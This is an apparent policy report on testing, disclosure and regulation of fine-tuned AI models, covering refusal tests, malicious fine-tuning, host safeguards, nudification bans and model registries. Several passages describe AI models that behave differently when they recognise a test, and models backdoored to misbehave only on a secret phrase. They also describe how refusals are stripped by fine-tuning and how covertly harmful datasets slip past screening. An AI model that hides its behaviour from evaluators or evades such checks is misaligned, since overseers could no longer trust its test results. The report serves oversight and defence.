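Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the tuned model's true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 500 tries is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance is still about 5% when p is 0.6%, so a model with a perfect score could still answer about one in 170 harmful requests harmfully. The firm would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure to rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence.

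All these figures assume that the prompts are separate requests. Fifty requests reworded ten times each provide less information than 500 different ones, so the firm should report how many distinct requests it used.

### What others need to interpret or repeat a test

The firm could draw most of its prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and add some about its own field. Its report on the test might look like this:

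| Item | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 440 from SORRY-Bench and 60 about clinics, written by the firm |
| System prompt | Same for both models, with the full text attached |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, answers of up to 1,000 tokens |
| Attempts per prompt | One |
| Grader and its error rate | Named model and version; wrong on 5% of 400 answers that people checked, half from each model |
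| Tester | The firm's own staff |

Large developers already publish some of these details. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, lists the system prompt and sampling settings for each of the four models it compares. Meta found that its model did better on written biology and chemistry questions without a system prompt, and tested it that way. Someone who repeated the test with the usual prompt might get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the model was less capable in these subjects.

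Readers cannot compare a score based on one attempt with a score based on ten, because more attempts give a model more chances to succeed. Meta gave each model ten attempts at each hacking task and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked, because a real attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of them has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model that gives a harmful answer on 2% of attempts has about an 18% chance of giving at least one in ten attempts.

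Most developers use another AI model to grade answers, and these graders make mistakes. Suppose the firm's grader mislabels 5% of refusals as compliance and 5% of compliance as refusals. The base model's true compliance rate of 2% would then appear as 6.8%, and the tuned model's 9% as 13.1%. Both figures are well above the true rates, but the gap between them is 6.3 points, close to the true 7, which is another reason to report the difference.

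The errors cancel out like this only if the grader is equally accurate on both models. The single-letter answers that Llama Guard misclassified came from tuned models, so a grader's accuracy can differ between the two. People should check a sample of answers from each model and report the grader's error rate for each.

### Dividing the tests between developers

Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer run general tests and the adapter run tests in the field of use. They also propose repeating the original tests on the modified model and analysing any differences. A second adapter that modified the model again could run the same tests, so the method would work for any number of successive adapters.

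One of their examples is a chatbot that assesses whether people qualify for car insurance. If it discriminates against some applicants only after fine-tuning, they conclude that the tuning data must be at fault. But a high learning rate can also damage a model, so the developer who fine-tuned it should also examine the training settings.

The adapter needs access to the base model to test it, because scores copied from the original developer's page probably came from different settings or a different grader. An adapter who uses an open-weight model can keep a copy, but one who tunes a closed model depends on the host for access. A disclosure rule could require hosts to keep the base version available for testing for as long as they offer models tuned from it.

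Thinking Machines tells developers who build on Inkling to test its performance, safety and fairness for their own use, language and population. A developer would learn little from a general English benchmark about how a model drafts letters for Portuguese clinics.

Hacker and Holweg accept that their full approach could be prohibitive for small firms, which could rely on consequence scanning and templates instead. But a scan would probably miss cases where fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. Even small firms should test for this with about 500 prompts, since the test needs little computing and software can run most of it.

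### Worst-case tests before releasing weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. A released open-weight model's refusal rate therefore gives little indication of what someone could do with the model after fine-tuning it. The original developer can find out by fine-tuning the model to assist with harmful tasks before release and testing the result.

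OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025 by removing the model's refusals and training it further in biology and hacking. It checked whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well.

Wallace and colleagues tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba that they compared it with, so they underestimated how dangerous those other models could become. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer direction for an error. They also warn against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. A report should therefore give the model's absolute scores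 as well as its ranking.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). One was to report refusal rates before and after the malicious tuning, and to show whether the model failed a task because it refused or because it lacked the ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for a version with its refusals removed but no extra training in biology or hacking, so readers can see how much of the later improvement came from skill. But METR noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level, so outsiders cannot check how the company got from the scores to its conclusion.

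Thinking Machines ran a similar test before releasing Inkling and its smaller version in July 2026, and described it in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related science and hacking. It concluded that they offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models provide. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's study because the company describes training the models to comply, but not training them to be better at causing harm. It also published no scores for the tuned versions in that post or on the model card, so readers cannot check its conclusion from either.

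Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that ordinary users can download a model whose safeguards a skilled team has already removed. Meta said it intended to explore such tests in future.

These tests are still rare. Writing before the Inkling post, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). There is also no standard procedure. The outcome depends on the training data, the learning rate and the number of training steps, and people can also alter a model by compressing it, merging it with another or deleting some of its weights.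 Testing every combination would cost too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

A tester can also stop training too soon. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against malicious fine-tuning on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end of training than at release, though some attacks also damaged its general abilities. The developer should therefore report how long it trained the model and whether the harmfulness scores were still rising when it stopped. Even then, another team with more time or better data might push the scores higher.

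### How scores can mislead

Developers can choose which results to publish. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that conclusions about a tuned model's safety could change with the benchmark and the grader, so a developer who tries several has a good chance of finding a combination that makes the model look safer. An adapter could also train five versions with different seeds and sell the one with the best safety score. This is a sensible way to pick a model, but the best score is probably partly luck, so the adapter should test the chosen version again on new prompts.

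Pre-registration makes selective reporting harder because the developer commits to its tests, graders and thresholds before it sees any results. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models, but it accepts regular updates if the public or outside reviewers see them before testing begins. OpenAI told METR that it had pre-registered its biology and chemistry thresholds internally, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept to them. A dishonest developer could also run the tests privately before registering them. Regulators could make this harder for small adapters by prescribing a short, fixed set of tests.

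The questions in a fixed set may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well by remembering the answers. OpenAI did not report its tuned model's hacking scores on contests used in training, and it blocked websites with contest solutions. Wallace and colleagues also built a new biology test from laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not online.

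Secret questions are the best protection against this, but outsiders cannot repeat the test, and expert questions are expensive to write. The version of the new biology test that OpenAI used to compare models with experts had 52 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way. For refusals, a regulator could publish some prompts for adapters to use and keep others for spot checks. A model that did much better on the published prompts would deserve a closer look.

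Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had an outside organisation, Apollo Research, check the model for this and other behaviours. The clinic-letter firm could hide some of its harmful requests in realistic case notes and compare the model's responses with those it gives to the same requests in a plain list. If the tuned model refused the plain requests but complied with the hidden ones, readers should not rely on its score for the list. But a more capable model might recognise the realistic version too, and this method would be unlikely to uncover a model trained to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase.

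Finally, a test of dangerous capability may mostly measure general ability. Fine-tuning that improves a model's science may raise its score on questions about biological weapons, while fine-tuning that damages the model may lower its score and make it look safer. Thinking Machines says dangerous capability is commonly assumed to be closely linked to general intelligence, but suspects the link is weaker in biology, where much of the knowledge comes from particular documents.

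Developers can help readers by reporting general ability alongside the dangerous capability and looking for a mismatch. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini in this way. The two models had similar general scores, so a gap in biology would have pointed to the reduced biology data. Such a comparison helps explain a score, but it cannot show that the model is harmless. A model that improves at virology along with everything else can still give more help to someone trying to make a weapon.

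## Reporting safeguards against malicious use

Tests of a tuned model show how it responds to harmful requests, but not who can obtain it or what happens when someone misuses it. A fine-tuning service can check its customers, screen their data and switch a model off. The developer of an open-weight model must build in most safeguards before release because it cannot see how people use the weights afterwards. Both can report their safeguards and how well they work, although some details would help attackers. The EU bans certain AI systems no matter how well their makers document them, and the UK has passed a similar law.

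### A job on a fine-tuning service

If the clinic-letter firm tuned its model through a service, the host could intervene at six points:

| Step | What the host does | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | Checks who the customer is and what the model is for | Checks made, applicants refused, refusals reversed on appeal |
| Data screening | Looks for harmful examples in the uploaded data | Detection rate, false-alarm rate, jobs rejected |
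| Limits on training | Restricts the base models, methods and settings | Settings allowed, any refusal examples the host adds |
| Testing | Compares the tuned model with its base before the customer can use it | Pass mark, share of models blocked |
| Monitoring | Looks for misuse in prompts and answers | Confirmed cases, time from first misuse to detection |
| Withdrawal | Disables the model or the account | Models disabled, time from detection to shutdown |

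Counts of refused customers or rejected jobs are easy to publish but hard to interpret. A host that turns away 2% of applicants may be careful, or it may attract few people with bad intentions. The number of refusals reversed on appeal is more useful, because it shows how often the host turned away legitimate customers.

A host's limits on training, such as a cap on the learning rate, can reduce harm, but they can also prevent customers from taking their own precautions. OpenAI's service did not let Schreiber and Goldstein stop GPT-4o's training early to prevent emergent misalignment. The host should therefore state which settings customers control. It should also tell customers if it adds its own refusal examples, so that they can describe the training accurately.

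Because a host tests many tuned models, it could publish figures that no single adapter has. For example, it might report that the refusal rate fell by one percentage point in the median model and by more than eight in the worst 5%. Regulators could use such figures to set a threshold for declines in the refusal rate. The host should count jobs that fail for technical reasons separately from the models it blocks.

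A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase would probably pass these tests, so the host also has to monitor how customers use their models. The host should report how long it takes to detect misuse and how long it then takes to disable the model, giving the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median. Suppose misuse starts at noon, the host notices at six and disables the model at eight. An account that sends 1,000 requests an hour would receive 6,000 answers before detection and another 2,000 before shutdown. If the host reported only the time from detection to shutdown, readers would not learn about the first six hours of misuse.

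### What the main services still offer

The largest hosts differ in how much of this they can do. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and will stop all new training jobs in January 2027. Since July 2026 it has refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

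OpenAI will need to monitor tuned models after it stops training them. If it finds in March 2027 that a customer's model no longer refuses harmful requests, the customer will not be able to fix the model by training it again on the service, but OpenAI could filter its answers or disable the model.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding agents, writes that business customers can tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon stores the weights of models tuned on Bedrock, so it can withdraw them. It does not keep the training data, which protects the clinic-letter firm's patients but prevents Amazon from rescanning old uploads when it improves its screening.

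Thinking Machines can screen the data on its Tinker service and close an account, but it cannot monitor or withdraw a model that a customer has downloaded. A host should therefore report whether customers can download weights. Otherwise, a reader might assume that a short shutdown time applies to every model the host has trained.

### How reliable data screening is

A report has to specify whether a screening tool's error rates are for single examples or whole jobs. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples. In the clinic-letter firm's 25,000 letters, it would produce about 25 false alarms, perhaps in letters about overdoses or opioid prescriptions. If the host rejected any job with a single flag, it would almost certainly reject the firm's. If the host tolerated 25 flags, it would accept a dataset containing the ten harmful examples that were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5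 Turbo's refusals.

The host could remove the flagged letters automatically or ask a person to read them. Automatic removal costs the firm very little. Human review is more accurate, but it lets the host's staff see patients' letters, so the firm's contract with its clinics would have to allow it.

False alarms on whole jobs also matter because malicious customers are probably rare. Let p be the share of jobs that are malicious, d the share of malicious jobs the host detects, and f the share of legitimate jobs it wrongly flags. The share of flagged jobs that are really malicious is

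dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose a host handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, of which 20 are malicious. If it detects 90% of the malicious jobs and mistakenly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 18 malicious jobs and about 200 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. A press release saying the host had "blocked 218 suspicious jobs" would be true but very misleading.

The host cannot calculate the detection rate, d, from its ordinary work, because it does not know which malicious jobs it missed. It can estimate d by having testers submit malicious jobs. If it catches 180 of 200, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%. This estimate covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of, so the host should report when it last added new kinds to the test.

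Research gives reasons to doubt high detection rates for data screening. Screening cannot catch accidental damage from harmless data such as Alpaca, and deliberate attacks can also get through. Work on covert malicious fine-tuning by Halawi and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, showed that a dataset can train a model to comply with harmful requests even when every example looks innocent. Screening is still worthwhile because it stops careless and unskilled attackers with little effort. But a host should not present it as sufficient, and a report that covers screening but omits tests and monitoring deserves suspicion.

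### Protection that stays in an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model cannot vet users or monitor their activity after release, but it can report how much effort someone would need to make the model dangerous.

The most promising results come from removing dangerous material before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

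One pass through 300 million tokens of text would cost only about $132 at the Thinking Machines price for a model of similar size. Collecting the text would be much harder for most attackers, because it has to contain the knowledge that the model lacks. Measuring resistance only in training steps or dollars would leave out this difficulty, so the developer should also describe the type and amount of data its testers needed.

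The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an attacker could get around filtering by connecting one to a search tool. Filtering also does less to prevent harms that require little special knowledge, such as writing harassing messages. Nor can it stop attackers from training image generators on photographs of a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found that a small set of photographs can teach a model someone's likeness, and developers cannot filter out photographs that an attacker will supply later.

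A report needs test results as well as a description of the filter. OpenAI could have accurately written "We filtered biology data" about gpt-oss, even though the filtering had no clear effect. A better entry would give the subjects filtered, the share of documents removed, the filter's error rate on a human-checked sample, and the model's scores after hostile fine-tuning.

Developers can also train a finished model to resist tampering. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and looks for weights that remain safe afterwards. It minimises

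L_use(θ) + λ L_harm(A(θ))

where θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_use measures errors on ordinary tasks, L_harm is high when the attacked model is dangerous, and λ sets how much the developer cares about resistance compared with usefulness. The weakness lies in A, because the developer can simulate only some attacks, and usually short ones.

In every run by Zloczower and colleagues, malicious fine-tuning made the defended model more harmful than it was at release. A developer that calls its model "tamper-resistant" should therefore publish a plot showing how harmful the model becomes as the amount of malicious fine-tuning increases, including the point at which the defence failed.

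Staged release gives a developer time to find problems before it gives up control of the model. For example, it might offer the model through its own service for three months, then give the weights to a few vetted research groups, and then publish them. The report would give the dates, the test for moving to the next stage and any misuse found during each stage. Staged release works only if the developer is willing to stop, so the schedule needs conditions for delay as well as dates. Publishing those conditions in advance makes it harder to drop them quietly.

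### What hosting sites can report

Once the weights are public, the websites that host modified versions have the best chance of noticing misuse. Hugging Face, one such website, also runs models in "Spaces", free demonstrations that people can use in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. An AI model read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed signs of checking their output for unsuitable content, and none checked the prompts or images that users submitted.

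The researchers also asked the nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. To learn what people wanted from such tools, they set up their own Spaces, which recorded requests but always returned an error. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor.

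Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual, but the share across the whole site could be lower. The figure describes requests to a few unmoderated tools, which may attract people whom Gemini or ChatGPT has refused. A user who received an error might also have reworded the request and submitted it again. Even so, the experiment shows that a hosting site could measure demand for abuse with very little personal data.

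Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but it is unclear how well the company enforces it. In 2025, a spokesperson told the news site Transformer that the company was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it. She did not answer when asked whether the company took action before anyone complained (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). In July 2026, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company with serious concerns about what, if anything, it was doing to protect women and children (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

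A hosting site could report the share of removed models that the site itself found. It should also report how long removal takes and how many removed models return. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people in 2025, users uploaded copies to Hugging Face under names that didn't reveal their purpose, such as "Test model".

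Civitai had recorded a hash for every file, and researchers had a list of the deleted files. Hosting sites could share the hashes of deleted files and automatically block exact copies. A determined uploader could get around the block by editing the file slightly, but it would stop people from uploading the same file again unchanged.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Someone who knows a host's detection rules can prepare data that avoids them, but keeping the rules secret can also hide bad safeguards. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) tested ten websites that offer to remove people's clothes from photographs. Their main safeguard appeared to be a checkbox or warning asking users to confirm that they had consent. None rejected the test picture because of its content, and six displayed a nude version for free.

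A sensible rule would make measures and results public and reserve the working details for the regulator and its auditors:

| Subject | Public | Regulator and auditors only |
|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | What the host checks, refusals, successful appeals | Signs that prompt a closer look |
| Data screening | Overall detection and false-alarm rates, date of the last test | Rules, thresholds, test data, rates for each kind of attack |
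| Tests of tuned models | Pass mark, share of models blocked | Unpublished prompts |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Confirmed cases, response times, whether customers can download weights | Detection signals, details of individual cases |
| Pretraining filter | Subjects, share removed, scores after hostile fine-tuning | Search terms and lists of removed documents |
| Hosting site | Models removed, share found by the site, repeat uploads | Methods for recognising disguised uploads |

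The pretraining filter needs confidentiality because a list of the removed documents would show someone which material to use to restore the knowledge to the model. Evasion, the usual reason for keeping a filter secret, is not a concern once the filter has run.

If a host reports that it catches 95% of test attacks, an attacker learns that a few attacks succeed, but not which ones. If the host also published the rules it uses to catch them, the attacker could privately revise and check a dataset until it passed. Publishing only the figure reveals far less to attackers, and customers can still use it to compare hosts.

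The split works less well for a host that catches only 60%, because publishing that number could attract malicious customers. The regulator could receive the result first and give the host a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to improve before publication. The drawback is that buyers would be uninformed during that time. But the host would have much more reason to fix the problem than if its result stayed secret indefinitely.

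AI Forensics made a similar choice, publishing its findings after telling Hugging Face about them. It acknowledged that the publicity might lead more people to the tools, but went ahead because users were already finding them without help. That reasoning applies whenever abusers already know about a weakness and the public does not.

A host could also cheat by choosing easy test attacks. Outsiders who saw a detection rate of, say, 99% would not know how hard the attacks were, so the regulator should supply at least some of the test data. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators of undressing sites will need either full access to how the sites process pictures or legal protection to test them with real photographs donated for the purpose. Real photographs would make the test more convincing, since a site might handle a synthetic face differently.

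The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the ban on undressing tools, treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the prohibited output. A company needs test results to show that its safeguards meet this standard, so publishing a summary of them would add little work.

The clinic-letter firm needs a much shorter statement. It could report that it sells only to clinics whose registration it has checked and that its tool accepts only case notes. It could also report how many of 500 harmful requests still got through and where to report misuse. None of this would help an attacker much, but the firm could leave out how its software recognises text that is not a case note.

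### Models that disclosure cannot make lawful

Some fine-tuned models are so harmful that a disclosure rule is not the right remedy. The EU's ban on undressing tools took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

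A provider breaks the law by offering a system intended for such output. It also breaks the law if the output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider can use its records to defend itself only in the second case, by showing that its safeguards were adequate. The ban allows intimate images made with consent, but a system built to make them needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown, and a box ticked by whoever uploads the photograph is very weak evidence of it.

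Responsibility for a fine-tuned model's safeguards may depend on whether the fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification. Suppose a developer releases an image model that refuses to undress people, and a stranger removes the refusals with a LoRA module trained in 15 minutes. If that change is significant, the developer has probably complied and the stranger is responsible for the altered system. Otherwise, the developer may have to make its safeguards much harder to remove. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so it can still add examples of significant modifications.

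AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital rights organisation, argued in April that open-source developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misuse their systems. The final text largely follows this position, since it requires corrective measures that are reasonable for the way a developer released its system. This is fair to developers who cannot recall their weights, but it makes what they do before release more important.

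The ban applies to AI systems, and under Recital 97 of the AI Act a model is not a system until someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A LoRA module offered only as a file may therefore fall outside the ban. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) presents this sort of upstream supply as a reason to think a ban on apps will miss its target. The argument is stronger for files than for Spaces, which come with an interface. For a Space, the harder question is whether its builder or Hugging Face counts as the provider.

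The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines tools more broadly but covers fewer kinds of image. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, where "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. A LoRA module made for that purpose would clearly qualify. The Act contains matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, it also has new offences aimed at generators of intimate images, and these apply to individuals as well as companies.

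| | EU ban | UK offence on child abuse image generators |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems | Any program, file or service |
| General image tools | Unlawful if such output is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Probably lawful unless someone made or adapted the tool for such images |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of annual turnover | Five years in prison |
| Status | In force since December 2, 2026 | Passed in April 2026, not in force as of August |

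A website that stores a user's file does not commit the UK offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This protects honest hosts from liability for millions of uploads they have never examined, but it also gives careless hosts a reason not to check. Requiring sites to publish what share of the models they removed were ones they had found themselves would counter that incentive.

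Neither law depends on the maker's cooperation. A person who fine-tunes a model to produce such images will not file an honest report, so investigators will have to find the model through hosting sites, payment companies and their own tests. National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the EU ban (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

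One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites show where disclosure could help enforce it. At least two of them sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. If companies that host such models for customers had to record who those customers were and what the models were for, an investigator could trace a site to its supplier even when the site's owner stayed anonymous.

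## Mandatory registries of models and modifications

An investigator who traces an undressing site to its supplier has to piece together records from many companies, if those companies kept any. With a mandatory registry, the law would require developers to enter basic facts about their models or modifications in one official list. China already has such a list for public AI services, and it includes many fine-tuned models. The EU's database covers AI systems for high-risk uses, and New York's will list companies but not their models. A registry can help officials find honest developers whose products share a fault, but it is much less useful against people who intend harm.

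### How a registry works

Registration lets developers go ahead once they have submitted the required facts, while licensing makes them wait for approval from an authority, which can refuse or later withdraw permission. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue for registration without licensing because they think safety standards for AI are too immature for officials to enforce with confidence.

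Lawmakers have to decide when a developer must register a model. Early registration gives officials more warning, but the developer does not yet know how capable the model will be, and many experimental models never reach the public. McKernon and colleagues would therefore require registration just before the public gets access, which for a fine-tuned model means before the first sale or upload.

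The clinic-letter firm's entry could be short:

| Part of the entry | What the firm enters | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number issued by the registry | Everyone |
| Product and status | Letter-drafting tool, version 1.0, on sale | Everyone |
| Company | The firm's name | Everyone |
| Direct parent and original base | Exact release of the 8-billion-parameter chat model (the same for both) | Everyone |
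| Emergency contact | An employee's name and phone number | Officials |
| Supporting documents | Modification record and refusal tests | Officials, with a summary for buyers |

The original base has its own place because an adapter may start from a model that someone else has already tuned.

McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct their registry entries twice a year. They would fine developers who fail to register, but would rely mainly on buyers to enforce registration. Any business using a model that must be registered would have to check that the model was listed, much as US pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. A clinic, for example, would then have a legal reason to refuse an unregistered tool, and officials would not have to find every seller themselves.

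### China's filing system

In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public must file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a commercial guide, describes two tracks. A company must make a full filing if it built its own model, fine-tuned one or runs a copy independently. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a lighter registration, which local offices handle, according to Digital Policy Alert.

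A company that fine-tunes a model therefore falls into the category with heavier requirements, regardless of how much computation it used. The clinic-letter firm would probably not have to file, because it sells to clinics and its letters are unlikely to influence public opinion.

The list grew from 346 services at the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), to 988 by June 30, 2026, according to AppInChina. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that companies completed 446 filings in 2025, or about 37 a month. The rate was about 40 a month in the first half of 2026.

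Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* counts 201 registered models in the city. Developers built 92 independently and fine-tuned the other 109, more than half, from models that were already registered. To publish that split, officials must know which models were built from registered ones, and an investigator would need that information first to trace a fault.

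ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that the registry tracks families of models rather than individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry. If only R1 had a flaw, the entry would not help officials tell which products were built on R1 and which on V3. The system also does not cover companies' internal tools, military research or overseas services.

China also requires live products to display the model's name and filing number. This rule lets customers look up a product without knowing anything about AI, and other countries could copy it at little cost.

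However, China's filing requirement works somewhat like licensing. Providers have to complete a security assessment, and ChinaTalk reports that the process usually takes two to five months. China's experience therefore shows that a state can get hundreds of companies to register fine-tuned models, but it is little help in estimating how much a light registry would burden them.

### The EU database and New York's list

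The EU's AI Act sets up a database of AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control, but the database does not list general-purpose models or modifications to them. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, and Hacker and Holweg note that it holds only metadata. An official who suspects a problem with a hiring tool could find out whom to contact but would not have a copy of the model to test.

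According to Mayer Brown, a provider can claim an exemption from the high-risk rules if, for example, its system only prepares material for a person's decision, but it must still register the system in the database. This is a sensible use of a registry because officials can see who has claimed an exemption and check the doubtful cases.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The duty to register high-risk systems should follow the same timetable, so the database will probably remain sparse for at least another year. Systems already in service on those dates are subject to these duties only if their design later changes significantly. If fine-tuning doesn't count as such a change, an older hiring tool that is fine-tuned may never appear in the database.

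From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, under the statute reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported facts change. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts.

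The filing section does not require officials to approve a model, so this is registration rather than licensing. It also does not require developers to name the model or its parent model. Fine-tuning affects only who must file, because the definitions published by the New York State Senate count a developer's later tuning towards the compute threshold.

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company that does not file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. For certain other duties, such as submitting required reports, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later violation.

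### Proposals for fuller registries

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a confidential national registry for models above a capability threshold set slightly higher than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model. It would be illegal for anyone, including customers, to use an unregistered model above the threshold.

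They present this as a light measure that need not come with any other requirements. But they would also punish deceptive entries with at least removal from the registry, and using a removed model would be illegal. The registry office would therefore have one of the main powers of a licensing authority, though only over developers who had misled it or told it too little.

McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, worked out a fuller design in 2024. A developer would register a model that met any one of four conditions:

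| Condition | The clinic-letter firm's model |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP in training | About 7.2 × 10²³ |
| At least 10¹⁴ training tokens | About 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| At least 10¹² weights active at once | 8 × 10⁹ |
| At least 10²³ FLOP, and either trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or shown to make dangerous work in one easier | Enough FLOP, but neither of the others |

The high-risk fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks and the effects of chemicals on people. The fourth condition is the most useful for fine-tuning, since it could cover a mid-sized model that someone had tuned to help with weapons. But applying the condition requires testing the model, and McKernon and colleagues considered the available tests inadequate.

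The proposed treatment of new versions borrows from US drug registration, where one entry can cover several strengths of the same medicine. A developer would group similar models into a family and report fully on the most capable one. A later version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous best by, for example, 20% in size, computation, training data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise, the developer would just add the version's name to the registry.

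This saves a lot of paperwork but works poorly for fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals adds no weights and very little computation or data. Unless a capability test detected the difference, the altered version would be listed as just another name in the model family. Making a change in refusal rate another trigger for a full entry would fix this.

Hacker and Holweg propose two voluntary databases. In the first, original developers would deposit copies of their base models, so that an investigator could compare a tuned model with its base even if the developer had since withdrawn the base. In the second, adapters would record the main features of their modifications.

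The deposit would be voluntary, but Hacker and Holweg suggest a new law under which courts would presume that the original developer was responsible for harmful output if it had not deposited the base model. The developer could rebut this with other documentation, or by showing the model to a neutral party in confidence. Hacker and Holweg propose no similar pressure on adapters, who would join mainly to show that they act responsibly, so those with something to hide would have little reason to take part.

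### Tracing a hidden flaw

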